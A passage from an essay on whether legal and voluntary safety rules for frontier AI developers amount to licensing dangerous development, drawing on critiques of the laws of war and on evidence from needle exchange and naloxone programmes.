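Investors are in a weaker position. Anyone who bought Anthropic's shares after reading 93 pages of risk factors can hardly complain that the company took risks. They could complain if the company had lied to them, much as a burglar could sue an accomplice who stole his watch. If two companies trained a dangerous model together and one sued the other for doing it carelessly, it would face the same obstacle as a safe-breaker suing a careless accomplice. If one company stole the other's customer records,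 however, the victim should still have an ordinary claim for theft.

An engineer who knowingly helped to build a dangerous model may have little right to compensation for the danger to herself, but she should still be able to report a breach on behalf of the other people at risk. She may be the only person who knows that her team skipped a test. If the law barred her report because she took part in the wrong, the public would lose its best witness.

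### Whether a model may be built, or only how

Legislatures can set standards for developers without waiting for an injured person to sue. The frontier AI laws passed so far mostly regulate how companies work and leave them to decide whether to build a model.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the clearest case. It requires a large developer to write, implement and publish a safety framework, according to the official digest in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). It also contains requirements on critical safety incidents (ISE Magazine, *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*). The state doesn't set a maximum level of risk. A developer has to follow the framework it writes, so SB 53 gives legal force to promises that the company chose and can later weaken.

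New York came closer to deciding whether developers may proceed at all. The version of its RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban applied only to deployment, so a company could still have trained such a model and kept it. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law.

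The dropped clause shows what a rule on permission might look like. The word "unreasonable" would have required someone to weigh a model's risks against its benefits, a proportionality test that an unjustified developer is assumed to fail. The company would have made that judgement first, and the state could have challenged it in court. Under the final act, a company that reports its risks properly has done most of what the state requires, however large those risks are.

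The European Union's AI Act bans a few uses of AI, such as certain kinds of social scoring. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce the risks they pose to society, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. These developers don't need a licence, but the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it, and can fine the developer for refusing.

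A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can meet these duties. A company that signs its safety chapter agrees to define in advance which risks it would accept, and to proceed only if it judges the model's risks acceptable. The code therefore covers whether to proceed, but the company sets the limit and makes the initial judgement, with which the Commission can disagree. The Commission's power over the market constrains a company that wants European customers, but it has much less effect on a model that an American company trains and uses only in its own laboratories.

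President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. However, an injured person might be able to cite a company's broken public promise as evidence that the company had been careless.

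| Rules | What they ask of developers | Do they limit which models a company may build or release? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents | No, beyond what the company's own framework promises |
| RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it | Similar duties | Yes, it banned deployment that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| RAISE Act, final version | Duties close to California's | No |
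| EU AI Act | Evaluate models, reduce risks, protect models and report incidents | Yes, through the Commission's power over the European market |
| White House accord | Adopt internal controls and outside audits | No |

In an ordinary legal system, people may do whatever the law doesn't forbid, so a company that complies with SB 53 is legally free to build its next model. International law bans aggression as well as regulating how wars are fought, but no comparable ban accompanies the American AI laws. The unjustified developer's duty to stop is therefore only a moral duty in those states, and making it a legal duty would require a separate statute.

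### Whether a certificate should protect a developer

Rules on conduct come closest to permission when they protect those who comply from lawsuits. If a certificate from an approved inspector blocked every claim for damages, it would in effect license the developer to cause the harm. California considered such a rule in SB 813, a bill on private organisations that assess AI systems, and then abandoned it. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) contains the bill's successive versions.

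| Version of SB 813 | What certification or an audit would do for a developer facing a claim |
|---|---|
| Early version | Certification would be an affirmative defence against liability for personal injury or property damage |
| Later version | Certification would create a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which the victim could rebut |
| Enacted law | The fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case |

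Under the early version, a developer could have defeated a claim by proving that its model was certified when the injury occurred, even if the victim had strong evidence of carelessness. By certifying a model, the inspector would have decided in advance that anyone it injured would bear their own losses.

The presumption would have been less generous to developers, but courts would still have started by assuming that a certified developer had been careful. Plaintiffs already have to prove negligence, so the presumption might have made little practical difference where the evidence was clear, but it would have mattered more where the company held the important evidence and the victim had little else.

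The enacted law has neither protection. Governor Gavin Newsom approved it on 9 September 2026, and the office of Senator McNerney, who authored it, describes it as a voluntary framework that takes effect in January. The text, as reproduced by GovBuddy, directs a state agency to develop, by 2028, criteria for designating independent verification organisations, which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers don't have to hire one to build or release a model. Failing to meet a standard under the law doesn't by itself make a developer liable, and a court can consider an audit but doesn't have to accept it as proof of anything.

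The legislature also included disclaimers similar to those in the treaty on wartime conduct. The law is not a state recommendation or endorsement of any AI system, and the agency must post a statement on its website that the same is true of its published criteria. A company may still advertise its audit as a sign of state approval, but these clauses would make the claim easy to refute.

An audit's value as evidence will depend on what the auditor examined. The law defines a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls and processes that a developer needs to comply with state law, which for a frontier developer includes SB 53. A favorable report may therefore show only that the company followed a framework it wrote itself. A court should give the report almost no weight on whether that framework was adequate.

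The law also protects the auditor's independence. The company under assessment may pay the auditor at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor may still have an incentive to please the company in the hope of getting more work the next year. The state can suspend or end the auditor's designation if a conflict of interest compromises its independence.

Certification would matter much less under strict liability, because a developer would have to pay for harm whether or not it had been careful. An audit could still help a court decide on punitive damages or an insurer price a policy. Weil's approach would therefore let a state encourage audits without making victims bear the cost when a well-audited model injures them.

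## The objection that conduct rules license the activity

California's lawmakers dropped the clause that would have protected certified developers from lawsuits. Such protection is the clearest way for a conduct rule to become a licence, but the licensing objection also applies to rules that give developers no protection. People who raise it often combine arguments that can be answered by logic with arguments that can be answered only with evidence.

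| Argument | What it claims | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | A rule on how to do something implies that one may do it | Logic, for what the rule entails; evidence, for what people infer from it |
| Good name and good conscience | Rules make a developer look good to the public and to itself | Evidence about attitudes |
| Displacement | Work on conduct norms uses up the political will for a ban | Evidence about politics |
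| Prolongation | Rules make the activity tolerable, so it lasts longer | Evidence about how long it lasts and at what risk |
| Complicity | People who write, audit or staff the rules share in the wrong | Moral argument about what counts as taking part, and evidence about its effects |

Critics of the laws of war made most of these arguments first. The historian Samuel Moyn argues in *Humane* (2021) that the United States made its wars less brutal after 2001 and, partly for that reason, found it easier to keep fighting them. In *Lawless in Gaza* (2026), he distinguishes three possible effects of such laws: they can make a war seem legitimate, prolong it, or draw attention away from alternatives to it.

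### Whether a rule expresses approval

The argument from approval fails as a claim about logic because "If you continue, take safeguards" does not entail "you may continue", as the ranking of a developer's options showed. But people often infer more from a rule than it entails. A father who tells his son to smoke outside if he must smoke hasn't given him permission, yet the son may think that smoking outside is fine. The father can prevent this, without contradicting himself, by adding that he wants his son to quit.

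Jochnick and Normand (1994), in *The Legitimation of Violence*, describe a similar inference on a much larger scale. The Gulf War against Iraq had a reputation as one of the cleanest and most legal wars in history, though they report that most independent studies put civilian deaths above 100,000. Leaders of the American-led coalition repeatedly cited international law to condemn Iraq and praise their own restraint. Jochnick and Normand argue that the term "legal war" suggests a just and humane war but means only one that complied with certain technical guidelines.

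They attribute the gap to the states that wrote the rules. In their view, these states deliberately put military necessity ahead of humanity, so an army could obey the law and still do terrible harm. They conclude that the laws of war have "facilitated rather than restrained" violence, and may have increased the destruction in Iraq. But they do not condemn the effort to limit war by law, and think countries may yet agree on limits that work.

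Kieran Tinkler, a legal officer in the Royal Air Force, thinks this goes too far. In the Lieber Institute's *Does International Humanitarian Law Confer Undue Legitimacy on Violence in War?* (2023), he points to the definition of indiscriminate attacks in Additional Protocol I, which went well beyond what armies did at the time. States must therefore have accepted more than the rules that good military practice already required.

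Tinkler also distinguishes two kinds of legitimacy, so the argument from approval has two versions. Conduct has normative legitimacy if it meets the right legal and ethical standards, and empirical legitimacy if people accept it. Obeying the laws of war can't confer normative legitimacy by itself, because those laws allow some conduct that rival moral theories of war all condemn. For example, a commander may lawfully attack a military target while mainly hoping to kill the civilians nearby, if he takes every feasible precaution and the expected deaths aren't excessive. Obedience may still confer empirical legitimacy, and governments act as if it does. NATO, for instance, defended its Kosovo campaign by stressing how carefully it had complied. But Tinkler admits there is little scientific data on how much compliance shapes people's views.

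The public might similarly take a developer's perfect compliance with the conduct rules as proof that it may build its model. Whether people make this mistake is a question of psychology, not deontic logic. But a legislature that left a known danger wholly unregulated would hardly be expressing disapproval of it either.

### A good name and a good conscience

Some critics of the AI industry fear that safety measures improve a company's image more than its conduct. In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, Remmelt Ellen warns of "align-washing", in which companies use alignment research to appear safety-conscious. He thinks this helps them avoid stricter requirements and recruit idealistic engineers.

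Safety frameworks may help a company's image even if nobody reads them. *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)* discusses companies' 2024 promise to adopt such frameworks. It observes that people pay almost no attention to what the documents say or whether companies follow them, and mostly notice that some companies have safety plans and others don't. If that is right, a weak framework earns a company nearly as much credit as a strong one.

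A developer's staff may also come to think better of themselves. In The Nation's interview *The Problem With Making War “Humane”*, Moyn says the novelist Leo Tolstoy suspected that people who most want to believe they are good are prone to rationalise evil. Moyn thinks humane war has become one of their favourite rationalisations. In *Holly Elmore's Shortform*, Elmore, who founded PauseAI US to campaign for a halt to AI development, similarly accuses safety researchers who work with the industry of a "mutual pact" to think of themselves as good. One respondent who had worked at OpenAI agreed that the companies had made it seem cool to race ahead, and thought that money, status and peer pressure affect even people who believe themselves immune.

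However, a standard that improves a company's reputation can also damage it. Moyn thinks that President Obama's promise of a war on terror without torture made Americans more willing to accept the war. According to polls, most of them approved of drone strikes, even when many couldn't name the countries the drones were hitting. In Gaza, by contrast, Israel's officials insisted that they were fighting within the law, but critics used the same law to draw attention to the brutality of the campaign, and the war lost its legitimacy for millions of people.

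How a conduct norm affects a developer's reputation depends on whether outsiders can see breaches and whether they care. A company that assesses its own compliance will mostly earn credit. The rule is much less flattering if the company must publish its security failures and its own estimate of the chance of catastrophe, although some companies will win admiration for their candour.

Ellen's own demands fit this pattern. He wants companies to admit bluntly that they are scaling up recklessly, would applaud employees who narrowed the range of uses their models are built for, and urges staff to become whistleblowers. These are all conduct norms, and his complaint counts much less against rules that inform the public than against rules that reassure it.

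### Using up the will for a ban

In 1899 the Austrian peace campaigner Bertha von Suttner went to the Hague Conference and was scandalised to see a peace negotiation turn into an attempt to make war less brutal. Two years later, the first Nobel Peace Prize went in part to Henry Dunant, who had helped bring about the 1864 Geneva Convention protecting wounded soldiers. Suttner was furious because she thought the prize was for people who prevented or stopped wars.

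Moyn, who tells both stories, says that her fear was premature. States did give priority to peace after the First World War, and in 1945 they banned aggression in the UN Charter. Treaties on wartime conduct had existed for 81 years by then and evidently hadn't prevented the ban. Moyn thinks the danger has become real only in recent decades. During the war in Gaza, he writes, politicians and their critics argued about how Israel fought, while hardly anyone seriously discussed how far a state's right of self-defence extends. He concedes that he can't show that discussing this more would have made the world better.

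The corresponding worry about AI is that safety frameworks take the place of regulation. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes the frameworks as a request to trust the companies to define the dangerous thresholds, measure the risks honestly and act on the results. It accepts that there was a reasonable case for letting them lead, since they understood their systems best and conventional regulation could not keep up. But legislators who believe the companies are managing the risks have less reason to pass a law. *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, written soon after the first frameworks appeared, adds that their framing implies that a long halt isn't an option.

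Elmore sees the same displacement in the careers of people who work on AI safety. She says most of their reasons for dismissing a pause come down to how supporting one would affect their reputation with the industry and their access to it. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she predicts that meaningful technical safety work will come only after a pause, once outside regulators have real power.

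The premise of this argument is that conduct norms and a ban compete for the same limited support. They do compete for the time of campaign groups and legislatures, but conduct norms can also produce what a ban would need. To stop companies from training models above a certain capability, a state must define that capability, find out who has enough computing power to reach it, and employ inspectors who understand the work. Good rules on reporting and testing require most of this too. These rules also produce evidence. For example, METR could check Anthropic's claims about automated research only because the company's policy provided for a report and a reviewer.

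The new institutions may not favour a ban, though. Inspectors who would lose their jobs if development stopped are unlikely to be its strongest opponents. Auditors who depend on fees from the companies have even more to lose.

Moyn compares two scandals to show when evidence of bad conduct helps to end an activity. News of the My Lai massacre in Vietnam broke in 1969 and strengthened a peace movement that was already large. The photographs of prisoner abuse at Abu Ghraib in Iraq came out in 2004, when no sustained movement existed, and the eventual result was a war on terror without torture. Gaza seems to him a third kind of case, in which the evidence discredited the war but, without a strong peace movement, may not have made much difference. If the same holds for AI, reports of a skipped test or a stolen model will help bring about a halt only when people are already campaigning for one.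 This gives people a good reason to keep campaigning, but it doesn't give them a reason to oppose the reports.

### Making the activity tolerable

In Tolstoy's *War and Peace*, Prince Andrei says he would take no prisoners if he had the power. He reasons that if soldiers showed no mercy, countries would go to war only for something worth certain death. Francis Lieber, who wrote a code of war for the Union Army in the American Civil War, also predicted that intense wars would be short. By contrast, Gustave Moynier, a founder of the Red Cross, predicted in 1864 that people who began by sparing the wounded would come to see all killing in war as monstrous. Moyn, in *“I Would Not Take Prisoners.” Tolstoy’s Case Against Making War Humane*, an excerpt from his book, calls both predictions unproven. Tolstoy gave up Andrei's view, but came to believe that making war humane could make it endless.

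American officials used the idea to advise Israel during the war in Gaza. According to a news report that Moyn quotes, they said a higher death toll would bring quicker pressure to stop, whereas a more targeted campaign could go on for longer.

Moyn's critics doubt that humane rules do much to prolong wars. Just Security's *Polemical Pacifism*, a review of *Humane*, complains that he asserts the effect without weighing it against other causes, despite considerable research on how long wars last. One such cause is that victory over terrorism is hard to define, and a leader who gives up on victory looks defeated. History News Network's *Not Humane, Just Invisible* agrees with Moyn that drones weakened demands for peace, but attributes this more to the fall in American casualties than to any sense that the war had become humane.

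A looser version of the argument relies on timing. *The Dismal History of the Laws of War* (2011) repeats the legal scholar Paul Kahn's remark that the laws of war multiplied in the twentieth century just as war became more destructive than ever. This is weak evidence, because destructive wars also give states a reason to write more rules.

A rule that makes AI development safer can still increase the total risk if it prolongs development enough. Suppose that careless development carries a 2% risk of catastrophe each year, and that public alarm would end it after five years. The total risk would be 1 – 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. If safeguards halved the yearly risk but also calmed the public, so that development went on for longer, the total risk would be about 4.9% after five years and would take about ten years to reach 9.6%. These safeguards would do more harm than good only if they more than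 doubled the length of development.

The benefit of weak safeguards is much easier to outweigh. If they cut the yearly risk only from 2% to 1.8%, about seven extra months of development would cancel it. The break-even point would also come sooner if models became more dangerous each year, because the extra time would fall in the most dangerous period.

A critic of AI development might follow Prince Andrei and hope that companies stay reckless, so that a frightening accident turns the public against them. This would leave people unprotected so that others could learn from their injuries. It is also a poor gamble, because the first serious accident might kill everyone, and even a survivable one might lead only to a promise to be careful.

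A review of Moyn's book in The Forward compares humane war with a campaign for milder slavery, with fewer beatings, and points out that hardly anyone would now take such a campaign seriously. This is a strong argument against offering better treatment as a substitute for abolition. But while slavery lasted, a ban on beatings would still have been worth having, and enslaved people had every reason to want both the ban and abolition. The Yale historian John Witt argues similarly about war in Just Security's *Oh, the Humanity*, writing that millions of prisoners of war lived to tell their stories and that containing irrational power even at the margins is "no small feat". Just Security's *War and What We Make of the Law* likewise describes the Geneva Conventions as rules that protect people when everything else has failed.

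Moyn doesn't recommend crueller wars either. He told The Nation that we should keep trying to reduce suffering in war, but should never separate that aim from the effort to prevent or end wars.

### The complicity of those who write, audit or staff the rules

Helping a wrongdoer can be wrong even if the help does some good, so critics can charge complicity without showing that conduct norms make matters worse overall. When the researcher Joe Carlsmith announced that he would join Anthropic, he wrote that companies like it were building something with a significant probability of destroying humanity's entire future. Elmore called him a "sellout", according to *The Moral Critic of the AI Industry*.

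The charge fits some people who work on the rules less well than others. A legislator who requires companies to guard their models does not help build them. Conduct norms grant no permission, so they fall outside McMahan's claim that whoever grants soldiers a permission to kill bears some responsibility for how they use it.

Auditors are more exposed to this objection, because a company can use their approval to reassure customers and governments. Military lawyers, who advise commanders on which attacks the law allows, are in a similar position. Völkerrechtsblog's *How Law Can Make War Inhumane and Banal* (2021) reviews a book about them by Craig Jones. Jones argues that civilians can die in disproportionate numbers even when nobody misapplies the law, so a lawyer can give correct advice and still help a terrible attack go ahead. Similarly, an auditor can correctly report that a company met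 a standard that was far too low. An auditor can reduce this danger by stating plainly what the audit did not examine and by refusing to let the company advertise the audit as proof of safety.

Employees are the most exposed. Ellen says that safety staff who can't hope to keep up with the growth of the models have a role close to ceremonial. A commenter who doubted this gave several reasons why someone might accept even a ceremonial role:

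- Safety researchers can at least see what the company is doing.
- Their colleagues may take the danger more seriously if they eat lunch with someone who worries about it.
- Employees can blow the whistle on reckless behaviour and leave a paper trail of internal warnings.
- The company's politics may change, and it would then help to have concerned people already in place.

Ellen replied that whistleblowing was the deciding issue for him. He could still hope that employees' presence did more good than harm if some of them exposed bad practice, but he couldn't see when they would ever resist if they only kept talking to their colleagues. This is a useful test because a researcher can decide in advance what she would report and to whom, and can check later whether she did.

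A commenter on *Safety researchers should take public stance*, who seems to work at an AI company, supports a halt but has stayed in the job. The commenter is 70–80% confident that a worldwide moratorium lasting decades would be a substantial improvement, and often says so at work. They would probably resign if large numbers of people at other companies felt the same way, but they doubt that this is the case. This resembles the companies' argument about their rivals, because each employee stays on the assumption that the others will. A pledge to resign together that took effect only once enough people had signed would test whether these employees are willing to leave.

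Some campaigners want to replace engagement with moral stigma. They argue that a decade of polite discussion, and of sending well-meaning people into the companies, has failed to slow development, and that warnings of extinction sound insincere from people who stay friendly with those who cause the danger. They want the public to condemn and shun the people who build frontier AI, including safety staff, until they leave and speak out. Others who share their fears prefer to call the work evil without calling every worker evil, because people who expect to be shunned have little reason to listen.

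Stigma needs limits as well. PauseAI condemned "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment" after an attack linked to a man who had reportedly posted in its online forum, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Within such limits, stigma doesn't have to compete with conduct norms, because the public can condemn a company both for building a model and for skipping a test. But if every conscientious employee left, there might be nobody to report the skipped test.

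### Disclaimers and a restated duty to stop

*Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* proposes that each framework open with a disclaimer. The company would state that its commitments are voluntary and made in the middle of a race, that it can't show they are enough to manage catastrophic risks, and that governments should not adopt them as policy. The paper also proposes renaming the frameworks "Voluntary Safety Commitments".

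A disclaimer fully answers the claim that a rule implies permission, and it gives critics and courts something to quote. It does much less to change the impressions of people who never read the document. Additional Protocol I has included such a disclaimer from the start, yet governments still advertise the legality of their wars. Renaming the document would probably achieve more, because many people see only the name.

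The critique also recommends that each framework refer readers to a second document, in which the company sets out the policies it considers sufficient and thinks regulation should impose. Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry partly do this, and they help prevent displacement by keeping a stricter standard visible. But a company that believes it is justified won't write that it has a duty to stop, so somebody else has to say it. A regulator could print on every compliance report that the report doesn't settle whether the developer should be doing the work. A legislature could go further and order an agency to answer that question by a fixed date, though neither measure would make a company stop.

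### Expiry dates

An expiry date can prevent a stopgap from becoming permanent by default. But if the safeguards themselves expire, the people at risk lose their protection whenever the legislature fails to act, and developers gain by delaying a vote.

It would be safer to keep the safeguards in force and tolerate the activity only until a set date. For example, a law could ban training models above a certain capability after 2029 unless the legislature has voted to allow it. If the legislature did nothing, developers would have to stop such training. However, this law would be a ban with a delayed start, and it would need nearly as much political support as an immediate one. It would also look like a licence until the date arrived. A law that only required a vote would be easier to pass, but a busy legislature could renew the rules every few years with little debate.

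### No legal shield

Some conduct rules have licensed wrongs. Witt recounts that, for nearly a century before the Civil War, Americans insisted that the laws of war protected slaveholders' property and forbade armies to stir up slave revolts. Those rules gave slaveholders an entitlement they could invoke against anyone who tried to free the people they had enslaved. A rule that only imposes duties gives wrongdoers no such entitlement.

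Rules for developers should therefore give no immunity from lawsuits, later regulation or orders to stop. This preserves victims' claims and removes the most concrete benefit a company could get from compliance. Companies could still boast about their audits, but they would have less reason to volunteer for audits that give them no protection, so a state that wants the audits may have to make them compulsory.

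### Authorship by outsiders

If Jochnick and Normand are right that the laws of war are weak because armies' needs shaped them, AI companies should not write the rules for AI. Similarly, a commenter on *Beware safety washing* takes the Fair Trade movement as weak evidence for heavily restricting the companies' say. *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* suggests a panel of risk-management experts, AI risk experts and forecasters. The panel would estimate, among other things, the chance each year that a particular state steals a dangerous model, and would publish its methods and results. A company could still disagree with the panel's estimate, but it could no longer present its own as the only one.

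As the history of war shows, outsiders who write a rule for developers also need the authority to decide whether a company has met it. Moyn writes that countries of the global south, after centuries as victims of imperial violence, were the main force behind modern humanitarian law. Yet the states that fight still interpret that law themselves, and so decide how many civilian deaths are excessive.

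Witt adds that international law rests on the consent of powerful states, so rules that ignored their interests would never have become law. A government doesn't need a company's consent to regulate it, so outsiders writing rules within one country have more freedom. They will still depend on the companies for technical knowledge, but a panel can question a company's engineers without giving the company a vote.

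## Evidence on whether such rules reduce harm or encourage the activity

Drug policy provides data for testing parts of the licensing objection. American police arrest people for possessing heroin, yet most states let public health programmes hand out clean needles for injecting it. The programmes' message, "if you inject, use a clean needle", has the same form as a conduct norm for developers that proceed with unjustified high-risk development. Opponents worry that the programmes make drug use cheaper, easier and more acceptable.

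Economists often treat the total harm from a drug as the number of users multiplied by the average harm to each. Clean needles reduce the average harm, but they could also increase the number of users or how often people inject. If clean needles cut the risk of infection from each injection by a third, injecting would have to rise by about half to bring infections back to their old level. But clean needles don't prevent overdoses, so any extra injecting would add to overdose deaths even if infections fell.

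### Needle exchange and infection

*Effectiveness of needle and syringe Programmes in people who inject drugs* (Fernandes, Cary and colleagues, 2017) covers 13 systematic reviews, which contained 133 relevant studies published between 1989 and 2012. The table gives the main pooled results. A figure below 1 means that people who used the programmes, or used them more, had fewer infections.

| Infection and comparison | Studies | Relative risk or odds (95% confidence interval) |
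|---|---|---|
| HIV, all studies | 10 | 0.66 (0.43–1.01) |
| HIV, higher-quality studies only | Some of the same 10 | 0.42 (0.22–0.81) |
| Hepatitis C, North America | 7 | 1.62 (1.04–2.52) |
| Hepatitis C, UK, a clean needle for every injection | 3 | 0.48 (0.25–0.93) |
| Hepatitis C, UK, the same plus substitute medication such as methadone | 3 | 0.21 (0.08–0.52) |

The HIV result favours the programmes, but the confidence interval for all ten studies just includes no effect, and results varied considerably between studies. The reviewers rated the pooled evidence as low quality. Hardly any of the research is randomised. Most studies compare people who chose to use a programme with people who didn't, and these groups may differ in other ways.

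Those differences can make a programme look worse than it is. In the 1990s, studies in Montreal and Vancouver found that people who used needle exchanges were more likely to catch HIV. Later reviewers pointed out that the exchanges had attracted cocaine users, who inject more often than heroin users, and that early programmes limited the number of needles per person. Pharmacies also sold needles, so the exchanges may have been left with the people at highest risk. After both cities expanded their programmes, follow-up studies found either no increase in risk or a fall in HIV.

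The North American result for hepatitis C may have the same explanation, and the reviewers who calculated it warned that exchanges attract and keep higher-risk users. But the virus also spreads through shared cookers and filters, even when people use clean needles. The British results were much better where people had a clean needle for every injection, and better still where they also took substitute medication.

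### Whether people injected more

The evidence on drug use itself is thinner. One of the reviews that Fernandes and colleagues cover found five studies of how often people injected. The frequency fell in one study and did not change in the other four. In a pooled analysis of 2,143 people in the UK, those who had both full needle coverage and substitute medication reported about 21 fewer injections a month. The medication could account for much of that difference, because its purpose is to replace the drug. People may also under-report their drug use to researchers.

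Studies like these also follow people who already inject drugs, so they could miss a teenager who starts because drug use now seems less dangerous. The licensing objection predicts this kind of effect.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention is much more confident. Drug Policy Facts' *Harm Reduction Service Programs / Syringe Service Programs / Needle Exchange Programs* quotes the agency as saying that nearly 30 years of research shows that comprehensive programmes don't increase illegal drug use or crime. The agency adds that new clients are five times as likely to enter treatment as people who don't use the programmes, and about three times as likely to stop using drugs. Those ratios suggest that programmes can help people quit, but people who join may already be closer to quitting than those who stay away.

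### A study that found more overdose deaths

In *Syringe Exchange Programs and Harm Reduction* (2022), the economist Analisa Packham tried to avoid these problems by comparing whole counties. She identified 86 syringe programmes that opened in 79 American counties between 2009 and 2016, and compared changes in health there with changes in counties that had no programme. If opioid deaths rose by five per 100,000 people in the first group and by three in the second, she would attribute the difference of two to the programmes. Her main analysis used about 14,000 observations, each covering one county in one year.

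In her preferred estimate, new HIV diagnoses fell by 15.4%, or about one per county per year, which agrees with the earlier research. But opioid deaths rose by 2.1 per 100,000, against an average of 9.8. That is an increase of 21.6%, or two or three more deaths per county per year. If both results are right, the typical programme led to at least two deaths for each case of HIV, a treatable infection, that it prevented.

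Packham suggests several ways a programme could increase drug use. Free supplies make injecting cheaper, users meet other users and may hear of stronger drugs, and a town that opens a programme may signal that its police will be lenient. Her evidence for the last is weak, since arrests for possessing opioids rose by 12.7–28% after programmes opened. More arrests could mean more people were using drugs, but they hardly suggest lenient policing.

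She ran 105 versions of the analysis. The estimated effect was an increase in opioid deaths in all of them, and it was statistically significant at the 5% level in 76. The two groups of counties had similar trends before the programmes opened. Deaths from alcohol and traffic accidents showed no significant change, so a general decline in local health or behaviour is a less likely explanation.

Other findings in the paper are less well supported. Packham reports the largest effects in rural and poor counties, but the rural estimate (2.5 deaths per 100,000) and the urban one (1.4) are both so imprecise that the difference could easily be due to chance. She also reports over 6,000 additional drug deaths nationally, but her estimate of four additional deaths a year from all drugs in each of 79 counties would total only about 2,500 over eight years, even if every programme had opened at the start.

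### Did the programmes cause the deaths?

The main doubt about Packham's results is whether fentanyl explains them. Fentanyl, an opioid up to 50 times as potent as heroin, spread through the American drug supply from about 2013, and the effects Packham found come mostly from programmes that opened between 2013 and 2016. McKenna argues in *Study Claiming SSPs Increase Overdoses Overlooks Nuances of Real World Drug Environments* that fentanyl reached different places at different times, and that local health workers may have opened programmes because they expected it to arrive. If so, the spread of fentanyl would have led to both the programmes and the deaths.

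The similar trends beforehand don't rule this out, because fentanyl might have arrived in the same year as the programme. Some of Packham's analyses allow for changes that affect a whole state in a given year, but fentanyl could still have reached one county before another. She also compared counties that had programmes with their neighbours, which probably received fentanyl at around the same time, and still found an increase. This makes McKenna's explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

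McKenna also objects that Packham's data leave out programmes that opened and then closed. If the surviving programmes were in the places with the worst drug problems, they would look more harmful than programmes in general. This is possible, but Packham found only two closures, so it probably explains little. A better objection is that Packham doesn't know what each programme offered. Only some handed out naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, so her average can't show whether a programme designed to prevent both infection and overdose would have the same effect. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Syringe Distribution Programs May Help Reduce Opioid Overdose Deaths* disagrees with Packham about overdoses, and notes that the programmes often distribute naloxone and connect people to treatment.

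Packham's findings and the older research can both be true. The older research dates from before fentanyl and mostly measures whether a programme's clients catch fewer infections, whereas she measures changes in deaths across a county. Her study is a serious but unconfirmed warning about overdose.

The United States may soon show what happens when syringe programmes close. Psychiatric News' *Federal Funding Cuts to Syringe Service Programs May Result in 56,000 Deaths* reports on a model of what would happen if the government stopped funding them. The article gives a total of nearly 40,000 additional deaths over five years, including 16,000 from overdose, which doesn't match its headline. Such a model can't settle the dispute, because its forecast depends on the effects its makers assume the programmes have. If Packham is right, counties that lose their programmes should see more HIV but fewer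 overdoses.

### Naloxone and moral hazard

Naloxone is a harder test of the licensing objection because it reduces the danger that might deter people from taking opioids. Economists use the term moral hazard for people's tendency to take more risks when something, such as insurance, protects them from the consequences.

Doleac and Mukherjee (2018), in *The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations*, studied the laws that American states passed to let people obtain naloxone without the usual prescription. States changed their laws at different times, so the two economists could compare places that had just changed theirs with places that hadn't. They concentrated on cities, where bystanders with naloxone are more likely to be nearby. After the laws took effect:

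- visits to emergency rooms because of opioids rose by 15%
- thefts linked to opioids rose by 30%
- arrests for possessing opioids rose by 17%, and for selling them by 27%
- opioid deaths didn't change on average, but rose by 14% in the Midwest.

They concluded that naloxone had made riskier drug use more attractive, and that this had cancelled out the lives it saved.

Some of these increases would have happened even if nobody had taken more risks. Suppose that without naloxone 50 people in a city would have died of overdoses in a year, and that naloxone saves 30 of them. Many of the 30 will go to hospital, and some will use drugs again, steal to pay for them, and overdose a second time. Their survival therefore increases the number of emergency visits and thefts. Doleac and Mukherjee acknowledge that they can't separate this effect from moral hazard. The distinction is crucial to the licensing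 objection, because it would be perverse to count drug users' survival as a harm caused by naloxone.

Doleac and Mukherjee's argument for moral hazard therefore depends mainly on deaths. If naloxone saves lives but total deaths don't fall, something must be adding deaths. But the laws may have done little to increase the supply of naloxone. Baltimore's main programme went from distributing an average of 508 kits a year to 9,339 in 2016, after Maryland changed its law, but most places have no such records. Doleac and Mukherjee had to use Google searches for "naloxone" instead, which rose by only 7%. If supply barely changed in many cities, there would be no reason to expect deaths to fall there, even if people took no more risks.

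Critics replied almost at once. *Does Naloxone Availability Increase Opioid Abuse?* (Health Affairs, 2018) argued that the results reflected poor measurement and other simultaneous changes. The health care writer Jan Greene reports that critics also thought the period was too short to judge the laws, and that emergency visits ought to rise because people who receive naloxone are supposed to go to hospital afterwards. According to Greene, the two economists reanalysed parts of their work and said that their conclusions still held. The published version, *The Effects of Naloxone Access Laws on Opioid Abuse, Mortality, and Crime* (Doleac and Mukherjee, 2022), again found more emergency visits and theft and no measurable fall in deaths. It also describes naloxone as having "a clear and important role in harm reduction".

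### Other studies of naloxone

Rees, Sabia and colleagues (2019) studied similar laws and reached a different conclusion. In *With a Little Help from My Friends*, they found that opioid deaths fell by 9–10% in states that adopted naloxone laws. An earlier version of the paper, which used death records from 1999 to 2014, also found no increase in the recreational use of prescription painkillers.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Rees and colleagues found that the fall came mainly from states that acted before 2011. Most states passed their laws in 2014 or later, and Doleac and Mukherjee included data from 2015, when fentanyl was spreading. Naloxone laws may have worked well at first and less well once the drugs became stronger. Doleac and Mukherjee also used monthly figures for cities and counties, which are more detailed than the annual state figures Rees and colleagues used,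 but the detail helps only if the figures are reliable.

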